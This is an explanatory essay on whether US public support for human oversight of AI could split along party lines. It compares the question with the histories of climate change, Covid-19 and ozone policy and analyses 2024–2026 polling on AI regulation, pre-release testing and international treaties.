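# Could human oversight of AI become a partisan issue?

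## What it means for AI oversight to become partisan

Human oversight of AI is the set of laws, institutions and practices by which people can inspect, limit, correct or stop AI systems and their developers. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Such agreement across parties can break down, as it did on climate change. AI oversight would become a partisan-coded issue if people came to treat a person's position on it as a sign of which party that person belongs to.

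AI oversight covers quite different measures, and a person can support one while opposing another. One is requiring developers to test a model before releasing it to the public. Voters in political battlegrounds strongly favored a government-designed safety test in a poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. A second measure is letting the government block a model, which goes further because failing a test does not by itself prevent release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September 2026 draft in which Senate negotiators would give the federal government that power. A month later, the AI company Anthropic was circulating its own draft. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that it would let the government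 block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A third measure governs how people use a model after release, by requiring that a soldier or commander, not the software, decide whether to fire. Testing alone would not ensure this, because a model could pass every test and still end up in a weapon that leaves its operator no time to refuse.

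Partisan coding matters because it could weaken accountability. Safeguards last longer when politicians are punished for weakening them, and in a democracy much of that punishment comes from voters. If people who value a testing rule would turn against any president who cancels it, the rule has some protection whoever governs. If they would turn against only the other party's president, each party can dismantle the rule while in office, because its own supporters, whose anger it would fear most, will excuse it. Own-side tolerance here means continuing to support one's party when it weakens a safeguard one says one values. Voters of either party could do this without changing their minds about the safeguard, so a poll in which most people favor oversight does not rule it out.

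### Three stages of partisan coding

First, leaders take opposite sides. Then their voters' answers drift apart, and eventually, on some issues, a person's position becomes a sign of identity. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, Morris Fiorina finds good evidence that politicians and activists split without public demand, and that the more attentive voters notice and follow. Abortion is a slow example. Delegates to the two parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to line up behind them. The delay may differ on other issues, but when leaders have only just taken sides, polls that show little partisan division are a poor guide to the future.

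A partisan split among leaders would appear in the public record as repeated votes in which most Republicans go one way and most Democrats the other, party platforms with opposing planks, and leaders who describe a position as belonging to the other side. One angry speech would not be enough. The record looked very different in May 2024. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, pointed to an AI accountability bill from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican who had not supported her antitrust bills. They also noted that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one for AI. Some cooperation between the parties continues. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with a stronger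 bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose two named backers are Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their joint support is mild evidence at best against a partisan split, because members of Congress work with the other party on many issues that divide their parties.

Once voters start to follow, the change appears in polls as a growing partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a question. To count as a sign of partisanship, the gap has to grow over several surveys that use the same wording, and by more than chance would produce. It can grow even while majorities of both parties agree.

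Identity is harder to observe. Dan Kahan (2016) writes in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* of positions that have become "a badge of membership" in a group. One symptom is that logically unrelated beliefs cluster. Separate bodies of evidence bear on whether humans are heating the planet and whether concealed handguns raise the murder rate, yet a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to the other. It would be a bad sign if views on testing AI models began to correlate with views on guns, or if strangers in an experiment, told only that a candidate wants strict AI testing, could reliably guess the candidate's party.

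The most telling sign that an issue has become partisan is how people treat evidence about it. In one study that Kahan describes, researchers showed members of the public a scientist with excellent credentials and asked whether the scientist was an expert on a topic such as global warming. Half the participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half that the scientist considered it low. Participants tended to accept the scientist as an expert when the scientist's view matched the prevailing view in their own cultural group. The same design would work for AI. A study could keep a researcher's degrees and publications fixed, vary only whether the researcher thinks advanced models are dangerous, and test whether Republicans and Democrats disagree about who counts as an expert.

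### Party cues, sorting and issue ownership

Political splits spread from leaders to voters through party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about which position its supporters should take. Following a cue can be reasonable, because few people have time to study model evaluations and a party they trust on taxes or schools may seem a fair guide. Experiments suggest that cues matter most on unfamiliar or ideologically ambiguous policies, according to researchers writing for LSE (2019). *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) suggests that they matter less once people learn about the policy itself. Most voters are unfamiliar with rules for AI developers, so cues could have a large influence on their views.

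Sorting happens when people's positions and their party come to match because they change one or the other. Journalists often call the result polarization, but Fiorina uses invented numbers to show that sorting can occur without any polarization. The right-hand column is derived from his figures.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap in share liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
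| Polarization without sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting without polarization | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |

In the middle row, no moderates remain, but the partisan gap is unchanged. In the bottom row, the overall mix of opinions is the same as before, but the gap has more than doubled. So a wider gap on AI would not mean that Americans had become more extreme about AI, or that overall support for oversight had fallen.

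When people's views and party come into line, it is usually because they change their views rather than their party. *The Partisan Sort* (Levendusky, 2009) attributes this sorting to leaders who define their parties in increasingly polarized terms, and finds that 75% of Americans whose ideology and party came into line between 1994 and 1996 had changed their ideology. Abortion may be an exception, since Fiorina cites a study in which people were more likely to switch parties over it than to switch positions. The parties can also sort without anybody changing, as younger voters slowly replace older ones. AI is probably more like the usual case than like abortion, since few people can have picked their party because of it.

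Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Pollsters measure it by asking voters directly, and more than 6,000 such questions appeared in national surveys over four decades. Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* finds that Republicans have long owned taxes and national security, while Democrats have owned health care and the environment. Each party owned its issues because it passed laws and spent money on them, and voters noticed that it made them a priority. This was true even though the owning party's policies were not especially popular and national conditions did not detectably improve when it governed.

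Issue ownership differs from partisan coding. Egan applies the concept only to goals that nearly everyone shares, such as safe streets, and thinks it has little use for issues like abortion or guns, where Americans disagree about the goal itself. Either party could come to own AI safety while supporters of both still wanted the same tests. Ownership would still have a drawback, because Egan finds that lawmakers respond less to shifts in public opinion on the issues their party owns. The polls on ownership also deserve some suspicion, since many people credit their own party simply because it is theirs. Stubager and Slothuus (2012), in *What Are the Sources of Political Parties’ Issue Ownership?*, studied Danish voters and found that partisanship was the strongest source of ownership beliefs on most of the issues they examined.

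### Disagreement without coding

People can support or oppose an oversight measure for reasons unrelated to party. Some in the AI industry warn that new rules could slow development and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, as the Washington Examiner notes. Evidence bears on that claim, including how long a review would take and how close Chinese developers are. The regulation skeptics whom Mehlman and Perault describe expect rules to stifle innovation, burden startups and protect the largest companies from competition. The optimists think government can manage unprecedented risks and should act before the harm arrives. Perault was head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm on the skeptical side, so this even-handed description comes from an interested party. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder is a vocal libertarian, was on the same side of this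 dispute as the Open Markets Institute, a leading critic of corporate concentration.

More recent evidence also suggests that judgments about the technology have mattered more than ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers several countries, found that views on regulation depended mainly on how risky, unpredictable and personally relevant people thought AI was. This is only partly reassuring, because ideology is not the same as party, and if views on AI became part of people's political identity, party would probably affect how risky they thought AI was. Republicans and Democrats would then disagree about how dangerous AI is, and both could sincerely say that they based their views on regulation on the danger.

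A widening gap between the parties therefore isn't enough to show that party identity is shaping how people judge evidence. Kahan gives a hypothetical experiment in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on whether humans cause global warming. All six agree that its results are three times as likely if humans are responsible as if they are not, so a reasonable person would triple their existing odds. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 1 to 2 and moves to 3 to 2, so she now believes humans are responsible. Rita, a Republican, moves from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 and still doesn't believe it. The other two Republicans had read the study before and already taken it into account, so their views don't change. The share of Democrats who believe rises from two in three to all three, while the Republican share stays at one in three. The gap doubles from 33 points to 67, even though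 nobody interpreted the evidence to suit their party.

A better test changes one thing at a time. Suppose a voter opposes testing AI before release because of competition with China. If that is the real reason, China falling far behind should weaken the objection. If the voter's answer flips when only the party proposing the rule changes, the voter was responding to the party. The same test applies to a voter who supports testing because of the danger and loses interest when the other party adopts it.

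### How to read a partisan gap

News stories usually give one margin of error for a whole poll, but that margin is the wrong one for comparing parties. The May 2026 poll from AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institution NORC, had a margin of 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults, 5.9 points for the 412 Republicans, and 5.8 points for the 486 Democrats (both party groups include independents who lean toward the party). These margins are at the 95% confidence level, which means that in about 19 of 20 such samples, the result would fall within that distance of the true figure.

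The gap is a difference between two uncertain numbers, so it is less certain than either. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the rule for independent samples, which is that their variances add. Republicans and Democrats in one poll are different people, so the rule applies to them reasonably well too. Since a margin of error is proportional to the square root of a variance, one squares the two margins, adds them and takes the root:

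√(5.9² + 5.8²) = √68.45 ≈ 8.3 points

Suppose 70% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans in such a poll favor a testing rule. Actual support could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 points higher among Democrats to 3 points higher among Republicans, so the 5-point gap doesn't establish either that the parties are divided or that they agree.

The 8.3-point figure is somewhat cautious because it assumes an evenly split answer. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) explains that margins shrink as opinion becomes lopsided. If about 80% of both parties gave the same answer, the margin on the gap would be nearer 6.6 points. To conclude that a gap had widened between two polls of this size, one would want it to grow by roughly 12 points, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four groups. Several polls moving the same way are better evidence than a large change between two polls. These margins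 don't cover errors from question wording or from who agrees to take part, and ABC News adds that no margin of sampling error can be calculated for opt-in internet panels.

Whether people see two groups as divided depends on more than the size of the gap between them. In April 2024, YouGov asked Americans to interpret hypothetical poll results. When 55% of one group and 45% of another supported a policy, 57% of respondents said the groups were divided on it. When the figures were 90% and 80%, also a ten-point gap, 70% said the groups agreed. An AI Policy Institute survey, reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. With party samples as large as AP-NORC's, that 12-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance, but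 most supporters of both parties would still want the review.

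## How climate change and Covid-19 became partisan issues

A 12-point gap is wider than the parties' gap on climate change in 1997, when about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. Over the next three decades, the climate gap grew to more than 50 points. Covid-19 divided the parties much faster, with Republicans and Democrats already behaving differently about a week after President Trump declared a national emergency.

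### Climate change, 1988 to 2026

AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* recounts that in the summer of 1988, drought spread across most of the United States, fires burned in Yellowstone, and the Mississippi fell low enough to hinder barges. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate committee that global warming was already happening. George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, told voters that anyone who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect was forgetting about "the White House effect". According to History News Network, both Bush and his Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, promised an aggressive approach to global warming.

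Republican leaders then changed direction. According to E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*, the party worried about climate change when Bush took office but had turned to doubt and inaction by the time he left, even though he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 article by the sociologist Riley Dunlap for the polling company Gallup, describes a similar change in Congress. Democrats had cast somewhat more pro-environmental votes than Republicans since 1970, and this gap became noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994. Voters were slower to divide. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment.

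Gallup first asked in 1997 when the effects of global warming would begin, and it has repeated the question often enough to show what happened next. The table gives the percentage who answered that they had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

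| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 | 52 | 4 | 48 |
| 2001 | 49 | 61 | 12 | 54 |
| 2008 | 42 | 76 | 34 | 61 |
| 2010 | 29 | 70 | 41 | 50 |
| 2016 | 41 | 75 | 34 | 59 |
| 2026 | 28 | 82 | 54 | 61 |

Dunlap's 2008 article gives slightly different numbers for 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. The discrepancy hardly matters, because in both sets of numbers the gap between the parties is within the margin of error for a Gallup sample of about 1,000 adults.

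The share of all adults who thought the effects had begun was 61% in both 2008 and 2026, but the partisan gap grew by 20 points over that period. This looks a lot like the sorting in Fiorina's invented example.

Both parties changed their views, Democrats more than Republicans. Between 1997 and 2008 the Democratic figure rose by 24 points while the Republican figure fell by 6, so the gap at first opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced. They had reason to be, since in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, called the evidence for warming "unequivocal". The Republican trend is harder to explain as a response to evidence. None of the voters in Kahan's hypothetical experiment became less convinced by reading the study, but the Republican figure fell by 20 points over a period in which the scientific case became stronger. Some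 of that fall must be due to changes in who is a Republican rather than to Republicans changing their minds.

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged on what causes warming. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats attributed it to pollution from human activities. By 2026 the figures were 28% and 90%. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action on climate change. Pew has asked about this for a decade, and the gap has always been at least 51 points.

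### The 95–0 vote

In July 1997, while the Clinton administration was negotiating the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which set conditions for the treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favor and none against. Biniaz explains in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution objected to a treaty that would bind developed countries to greenhouse gas limits without binding developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

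The debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that the senators agreed on little besides the resolution. Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, said that the science was unclear and that nobody should devise a solution before being certain there was a problem. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat and Hagel's partner on the resolution, thought humans were probably warming the planet. He wanted binding commitments from every major emitter, starting at once, and a forecast that China's coal consumption would more than double by 2015 alarmed him.

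Other senators had local reasons. Wendell Ford, a Democrat, feared for coal miners in Kentucky. Pat Roberts, a Republican, warned Kansas farmers about diesel tractors and about UN interest in the methane from their cattle. Hagel could also point out that both the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions, and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the draft treaty, so a senator close to either labor or business had a reason to vote yes.

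John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the cosponsors a "strange hybrid", because some of them wanted no treaty at all. He planned to vote with them anyway, since he thought a treaty without China and India would fail. Within minutes he and Hagel were arguing about emissions trading, which lets those who exceed their required emissions cuts sell the surplus to others. Kerry wanted it in the treaty and thought the resolution allowed it, but Hagel said he opposed it in any form.

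The resolution concerned only how to negotiate, so a senator could vote for it without hypocrisy, whether to get a stronger treaty or to get none. A lopsided vote is good evidence that legislators dislike a particular proposal, but poor evidence of what they would accept instead. The same applies to the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws.

### Which cues moved Republican voters

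Researchers disagree about why Republican voters became more skeptical about climate change. Dunlap and his coauthors emphasize organized opposition from a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and conservative media. They write that Barack Obama's election in 2008 energized this movement. In the spring and summer of 2009, groups such as Americans for Prosperity, part of a donor network led by Charles and David Koch, directed the anger of the Tea Party protests at climate legislation. The article is openly critical of the Republican Party, which may bias its account, but the organizations and their spending were real.

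In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became skeptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual measure for 1986 to 2014. They then used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes over the same periods, including messages from each party's leaders. Skepticism rose and fell with these party cues, and especially with cues from Democrats, even among Republican supporters. On this account, Democratic politicians first appeared in the news calling for action, and Republicans who distrusted them then came to doubt what they said. Political scientists call this an out-group cue, meaning a signal that pushes people away because of who sends it.

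Because a correlation between two series doesn't show that one causes the other, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They present it as further evidence that the cues have a causal effect. The historical evidence is weaker. Fourteen years of quarterly data provide at most 56 data points. Democrats are also likely to talk about climate change most when a treaty or bill has already put it in the news, so it is hard to separate the effect of their words from the effect of the event.

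"First" also needs some care, because Merkley and Stecula's claim is about what influenced voters, and Republican leaders had already spoken about the issue. The party had become more doubtful about climate change by the end of Bush's term, and Dunlap notes that conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh were attacking the evidence for warming in the 1990s, particularly around the Kyoto negotiations.

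The 2008 election provides a rough test of whether a party's own leader can reverse the trend. John McCain, the Republican nominee, had proposed legislation to reduce carbon emissions, and Dunlap wondered that spring whether Republican voters would move toward him. Instead, Gallup's figure for Republicans fell from 42% in March 2008 to 32% a year later. The recession, which drew attention away from most other issues, probably explains much of the fall. Obama's arrival and the countermovement are less likely explanations, because the Democratic figure also fell by 8 points that year and the Tea Party protests had barely begun. The episode suggests that one nominee who argues against his party's position for a few months has limited influence.

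The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on climate denial, Merkley and Stecula write that there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way". But an industry could help make an issue partisan without persuading voters directly. Dunlap and his coauthors describe the Koch network as funding groups that support Republican candidates and press them to take very conservative positions. If so, this funding helped push party leaders apart, and news about the leaders then pushed voters apart.

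Party cues don't have this much influence on every issue. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Beliefs about evolution presumably have another source, most likely religion. Few people grow up with beliefs about testing AI models, so public opinion on AI seems more likely to follow the pattern of climate change than that of evolution.

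A single news story also has little effect. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party cues in real news coverage barely change most people's policy views. This is compatible with what happened on climate change, where voters heard the cues for decades.

### Covid-19

The clearest early evidence on Covid-19 comes from *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021). For this study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 American adults about 38 behaviors, worries and policy preferences between March 20 and 23, 2020, when the first states were ordering people to stay at home. The researchers estimated how much Democrats and Republicans would differ if they were alike in age, gender, race, marital status, income, education, state and how urban their county was.

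| Reported behavior | All respondents | Democrats minus Republicans, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Sought information on Covid-19 | 55% | 19 points |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 points |
| Self-quarantined | 36% | 12 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 points |
| Washed hands more | 85% | 9 points |
| Bought sanitizer | 41% | 8 points |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 points |
| Visited a doctor | 5% | no clear difference |

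These gaps are much smaller than the ones on climate change, and most people were washing their hands and avoiding gatherings whatever their party. But the gaps appeared strikingly early, and party predicted the answers with striking consistency. Party usually mattered more than having a college degree or earning $150,000 rather than $50,000. When the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors from 87 variables, being a Democrat was selected for 31 of the 38 questions. The next most frequently selected predictor, having only a high school education, was selected for 17.

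Gadarian and her coauthors found that the partisan differences remained after adjusting for cases and deaths in each respondent's county. This adjustment tested whether the differences arose because Democrats tend to live in cities, where the virus arrived first. The differences also remained after adjusting for right-wing news consumption and, in a smaller urban sample, for local Covid-19 rules.

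The paper acknowledges that its survey can't establish that party caused the behavior. Democrats may also have overstated their caution, and Republicans understated it, to match what their party approved of. But other researchers found similar differences in people's actual movements, so misreporting can't explain all of the difference.

Republicans were more willing than Democrats to restrict international travel and tax imports in response to Covid-19, while Democrats were more willing to cancel public events, guarantee paid sick leave, and share the costs of testing and treatment. The survey found no partisan differences on restricting domestic travel, helping businesses, or letting state governments lead the response. The parties split mainly over measures that resembled issues they already fought about, such as borders and health spending.

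Republicans also don't seem to have a fixed attitude toward disease. When Obama was president, they reported more concern about Ebola than Democrats did, and they were less likely to get the H1N1 flu vaccine. Distrust of the administration could explain both responses, since people who distrust a government may fear that it will fail to stop a disease and also refuse the vaccine it offers. In early 2020, the president was a Republican who had compared the new virus to seasonal flu, and his supporters were less worried about it than his opponents were.

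*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used smartphone location data and 13,334 survey responses to track the partisan gap from April 2020 to February 2021. The gap persisted as people saw more of the disease, even among those at heightened risk of dying.

### The ozone layer, where the parties stayed together

Protecting the ozone layer also called for a global treaty, and the issue arose at almost the same time as climate change. In 1987 Reagan overruled objections within his Cabinet to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase down ozone-depleting chemicals, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. George H. W. Bush continued the policy. Jason Bordoff, a former climate adviser to Obama, praised Bush in Scientific American for bipartisan environmental policy, citing the ozone agreement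 and a trading system to reduce acid rain.

Ozone differed from climate change in several ways. The treaty restricted a small family of industrial chemicals, used mainly in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, whereas limits on carbon dioxide affect almost everyone who drives, farms or heats a home. Senators in 1997 could easily name constituents who would pay for those limits. Industry was also less united against the ozone treaty. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals, endorsed international limits in 1986. And a conservative president backed the treaty before opposing it could become the Republican position.

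The acid rain program suggests that a remedy doesn't naturally belong to one party. It relied on emissions trading, a market mechanism that a Republican president had promoted. In the 1997 debate, Kerry showed charts of sulfur dioxide emissions falling faster than projected while the economy grew, but Hagel still rejected trading for greenhouse gases.

Ozone is one case, and the evidence is about presidents rather than voters. The issue may have stayed cross-party partly because the treaty worked and most people stopped thinking about it.

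### Conditions to check against AI

These histories suggest four questions to ask about each dispute over AI oversight. They are not equally well supported.

- Who speaks first, and to whom? Leaders divided before voters did on climate change, and voters can react against the other party's leaders as well as follow their own. Trump's grouping of AI risk with climate change as a hoax, in September 2026, was a cue from the Republican side, and a campaign for AI safety led only by Democrats could have a similar effect on Republicans.
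- Does the remedy touch an existing party division? The Covid-19 survey supports this condition best, because the same people facing the same virus split over some measures and not others. A new federal agency, for example, would invite the old argument about the size of government more than a narrow testing rule would.
- Is the harm visible? This seems to be the weakest protection. Covid-19 killed people in every state and the gap persisted, while nobody could see the ozone layer thinning overhead.
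- Does organized money sit on one side? It did on climate change by 2009, and it did not on ozone. Its direct effect on voters is in dispute, so the place to look for its influence is among candidates and legislators.

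## What Republicans and Democrats tell pollsters about AI

For several years, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. By June 2025 the parties had converged, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats saying they were more concerned than excited. So before Trump attacked warnings about AI on September 14, 2026, worry about AI had been common in both parties.

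People who worry about AI can still disagree about what government should do. In polls on that subject taken before the remarks, the gap between Republicans and Democrats ranged from zero to 24 points. A question that named Trump and Kamala Harris produced a 65-point gap.

### More regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 77% answered "too little", compared with 53% of Republicans. That 24-point gap is well outside the margin of error, but more than half of respondents in both parties chose that answer. Only 7% of Republicans said the government had done too much, and most of those who chose neither answer said it had done about the right amount.

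People's answers partly reflect what they think of whoever is in office. A Democrat who said in 2026 that the government had done too little was also criticizing the Trump administration, and a Republican who was satisfied with what it had done may have been expressing confidence in Trump. Some of the gap would probably disappear under a Democratic president, but pollsters can't test that until one takes office.

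Annenberg repeated the question between June 16 and July 19, mostly with the same people. The August edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answering "too little", a gap of 22 points. The overall rise, from 65% to 68%, is too small to distinguish from chance. Opinion on data centers moved much further in the same four months. Opposition to building one nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so both parties changed their views without moving apart. (Annenberg also changed how it classified independents, which lowered their spring figure on regulation from 72% to 61%. Results for such small groups deserve little weight.)

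Republicans and Democrats differ less when the question doesn't ask them to rate the government. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, using a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together. 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose regulations that protect the public interest over ones that promote innovation. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), also from May, only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies, though that figure combines two very different policies.

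### Testing before release

The 12-point gap on formal government review mentioned earlier came from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. The survey included several other questions about testing, all printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). One described a bill in Congress that would require companies building the most powerful AI systems to run safety tests before release. The question gave an argument for each side, and 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported the bill.

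Most of the partisan gaps in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) are too small to mean much. The survey's stated margin of error is 4.2 points, about 1.36 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. Applying the same factor to its 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans gives a margin of about 7 points for each party, so a gap between the parties has to reach about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance. Even that threshold is rough, because the respondents came from opt-in internet panels.

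The largest survey of the summer was *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It covers 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, surveyed between May 27 and June 25. In nearly all of those places, at least two-thirds of Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats supported every proposal. Its national figures come from a separate February survey of 2,509 adults, in which 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans wanted certain AI programs to pass a government-designed test first.

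This test, which the Washington Examiner reported, would check for bias, privacy and security in programs that make decisions about matters such as insurance claims, loans and hiring. It is easy to mistake for a test of frontier models, but a voter could favor it without having any opinion on whether a chatbot might help someone build a weapon.

In the same survey, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, nearly the same figures as for the testing rule. Among these respondents, the agency did not divide the parties more than a narrow testing rule did, although the Covid-19 evidence suggested it might.

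### Other countries, and China in particular

Fox News also asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, and voters split 51% to 49%. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination and about six in ten Republicans favored acting independently, a partisan gap of roughly 20 points.

Party differences were much smaller on other questions about international agreements. In the Program for Public Consultation's national survey, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favored a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. In the summer of 2025, CISSM, a security research center at the same university, found that 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Overall support for that treaty had fallen from 81% to 74% in a year, but remained similar in both parties.

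Much of the difference probably comes from the alternative each poll offered. Fox News asked people to choose between coordination and national independence, which many Republicans value for its own sake. The Maryland researchers asked about a specific treaty, and in the 2025 survey respondents first read a briefing and the best arguments on each side. The AI Policy Institute's question, which fell between these two, asked about shared safety standards and included the objection that China might continue without restrictions. Support was 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

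It is harder to establish whether Americans would slow AI development if China might gain. According to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, the AI Policy Institute found in June 2024 that 75% of both parties preferred a careful, controlled approach to a race against China. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who feared China could choose it without giving anything up. America's New Majority Project also found in 2024 that similar shares of Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%) preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. It added that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI could soften this support.

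A later Politico poll asked about the tradeoff more directly. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Someone can consistently see the danger and still want to keep the lead, for instance if they expect Chinese developers to take the same risk anyway. Politico published the poll on September 16, two days after Trump's remarks, so it is less certain evidence than the other polls of what people thought before he made them.

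### Trust in government

Republicans and Democrats have most clearly switched places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to do this. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

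In a May survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds told CBS News (2026) that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents took that view, while Republicans were divided.

The table lists the results by type of question. The last column gives the gap in percentage points and the party with the higher figure.

| Type of question | What respondents chose | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
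|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24, D |
| More regulation | Protecting the public over promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6, D |
| Pre-release testing | A bill requiring safety tests | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Pre-release testing | Formal review, as for new drugs | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12, D |
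| Pre-release testing | National security tests by federal experts | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 56% | 65% | 9, R |
| International coordination | A treaty on large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation, Feb. 2026 | 82% | 78% | 4, D |
| International coordination | Coordinating over acting independently | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20, D |
| Slowing down if China gains | A careful approach over a race | Tech Newsday, June 2024 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
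| Trust in government | Little or no confidence in it to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 54% | 70% | 16, R |
| Trust in government | Little or no confidence in it to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, Feb. 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13, D |

### Why naming someone changes the gap

When a question names a president, people without a settled view of the policy can answer with their view of the president. An extreme example is a question in Annenberg's spring survey about whether Harris would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI had she been president instead of Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said "better," compared with 8% of Republicans. The same respondents were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

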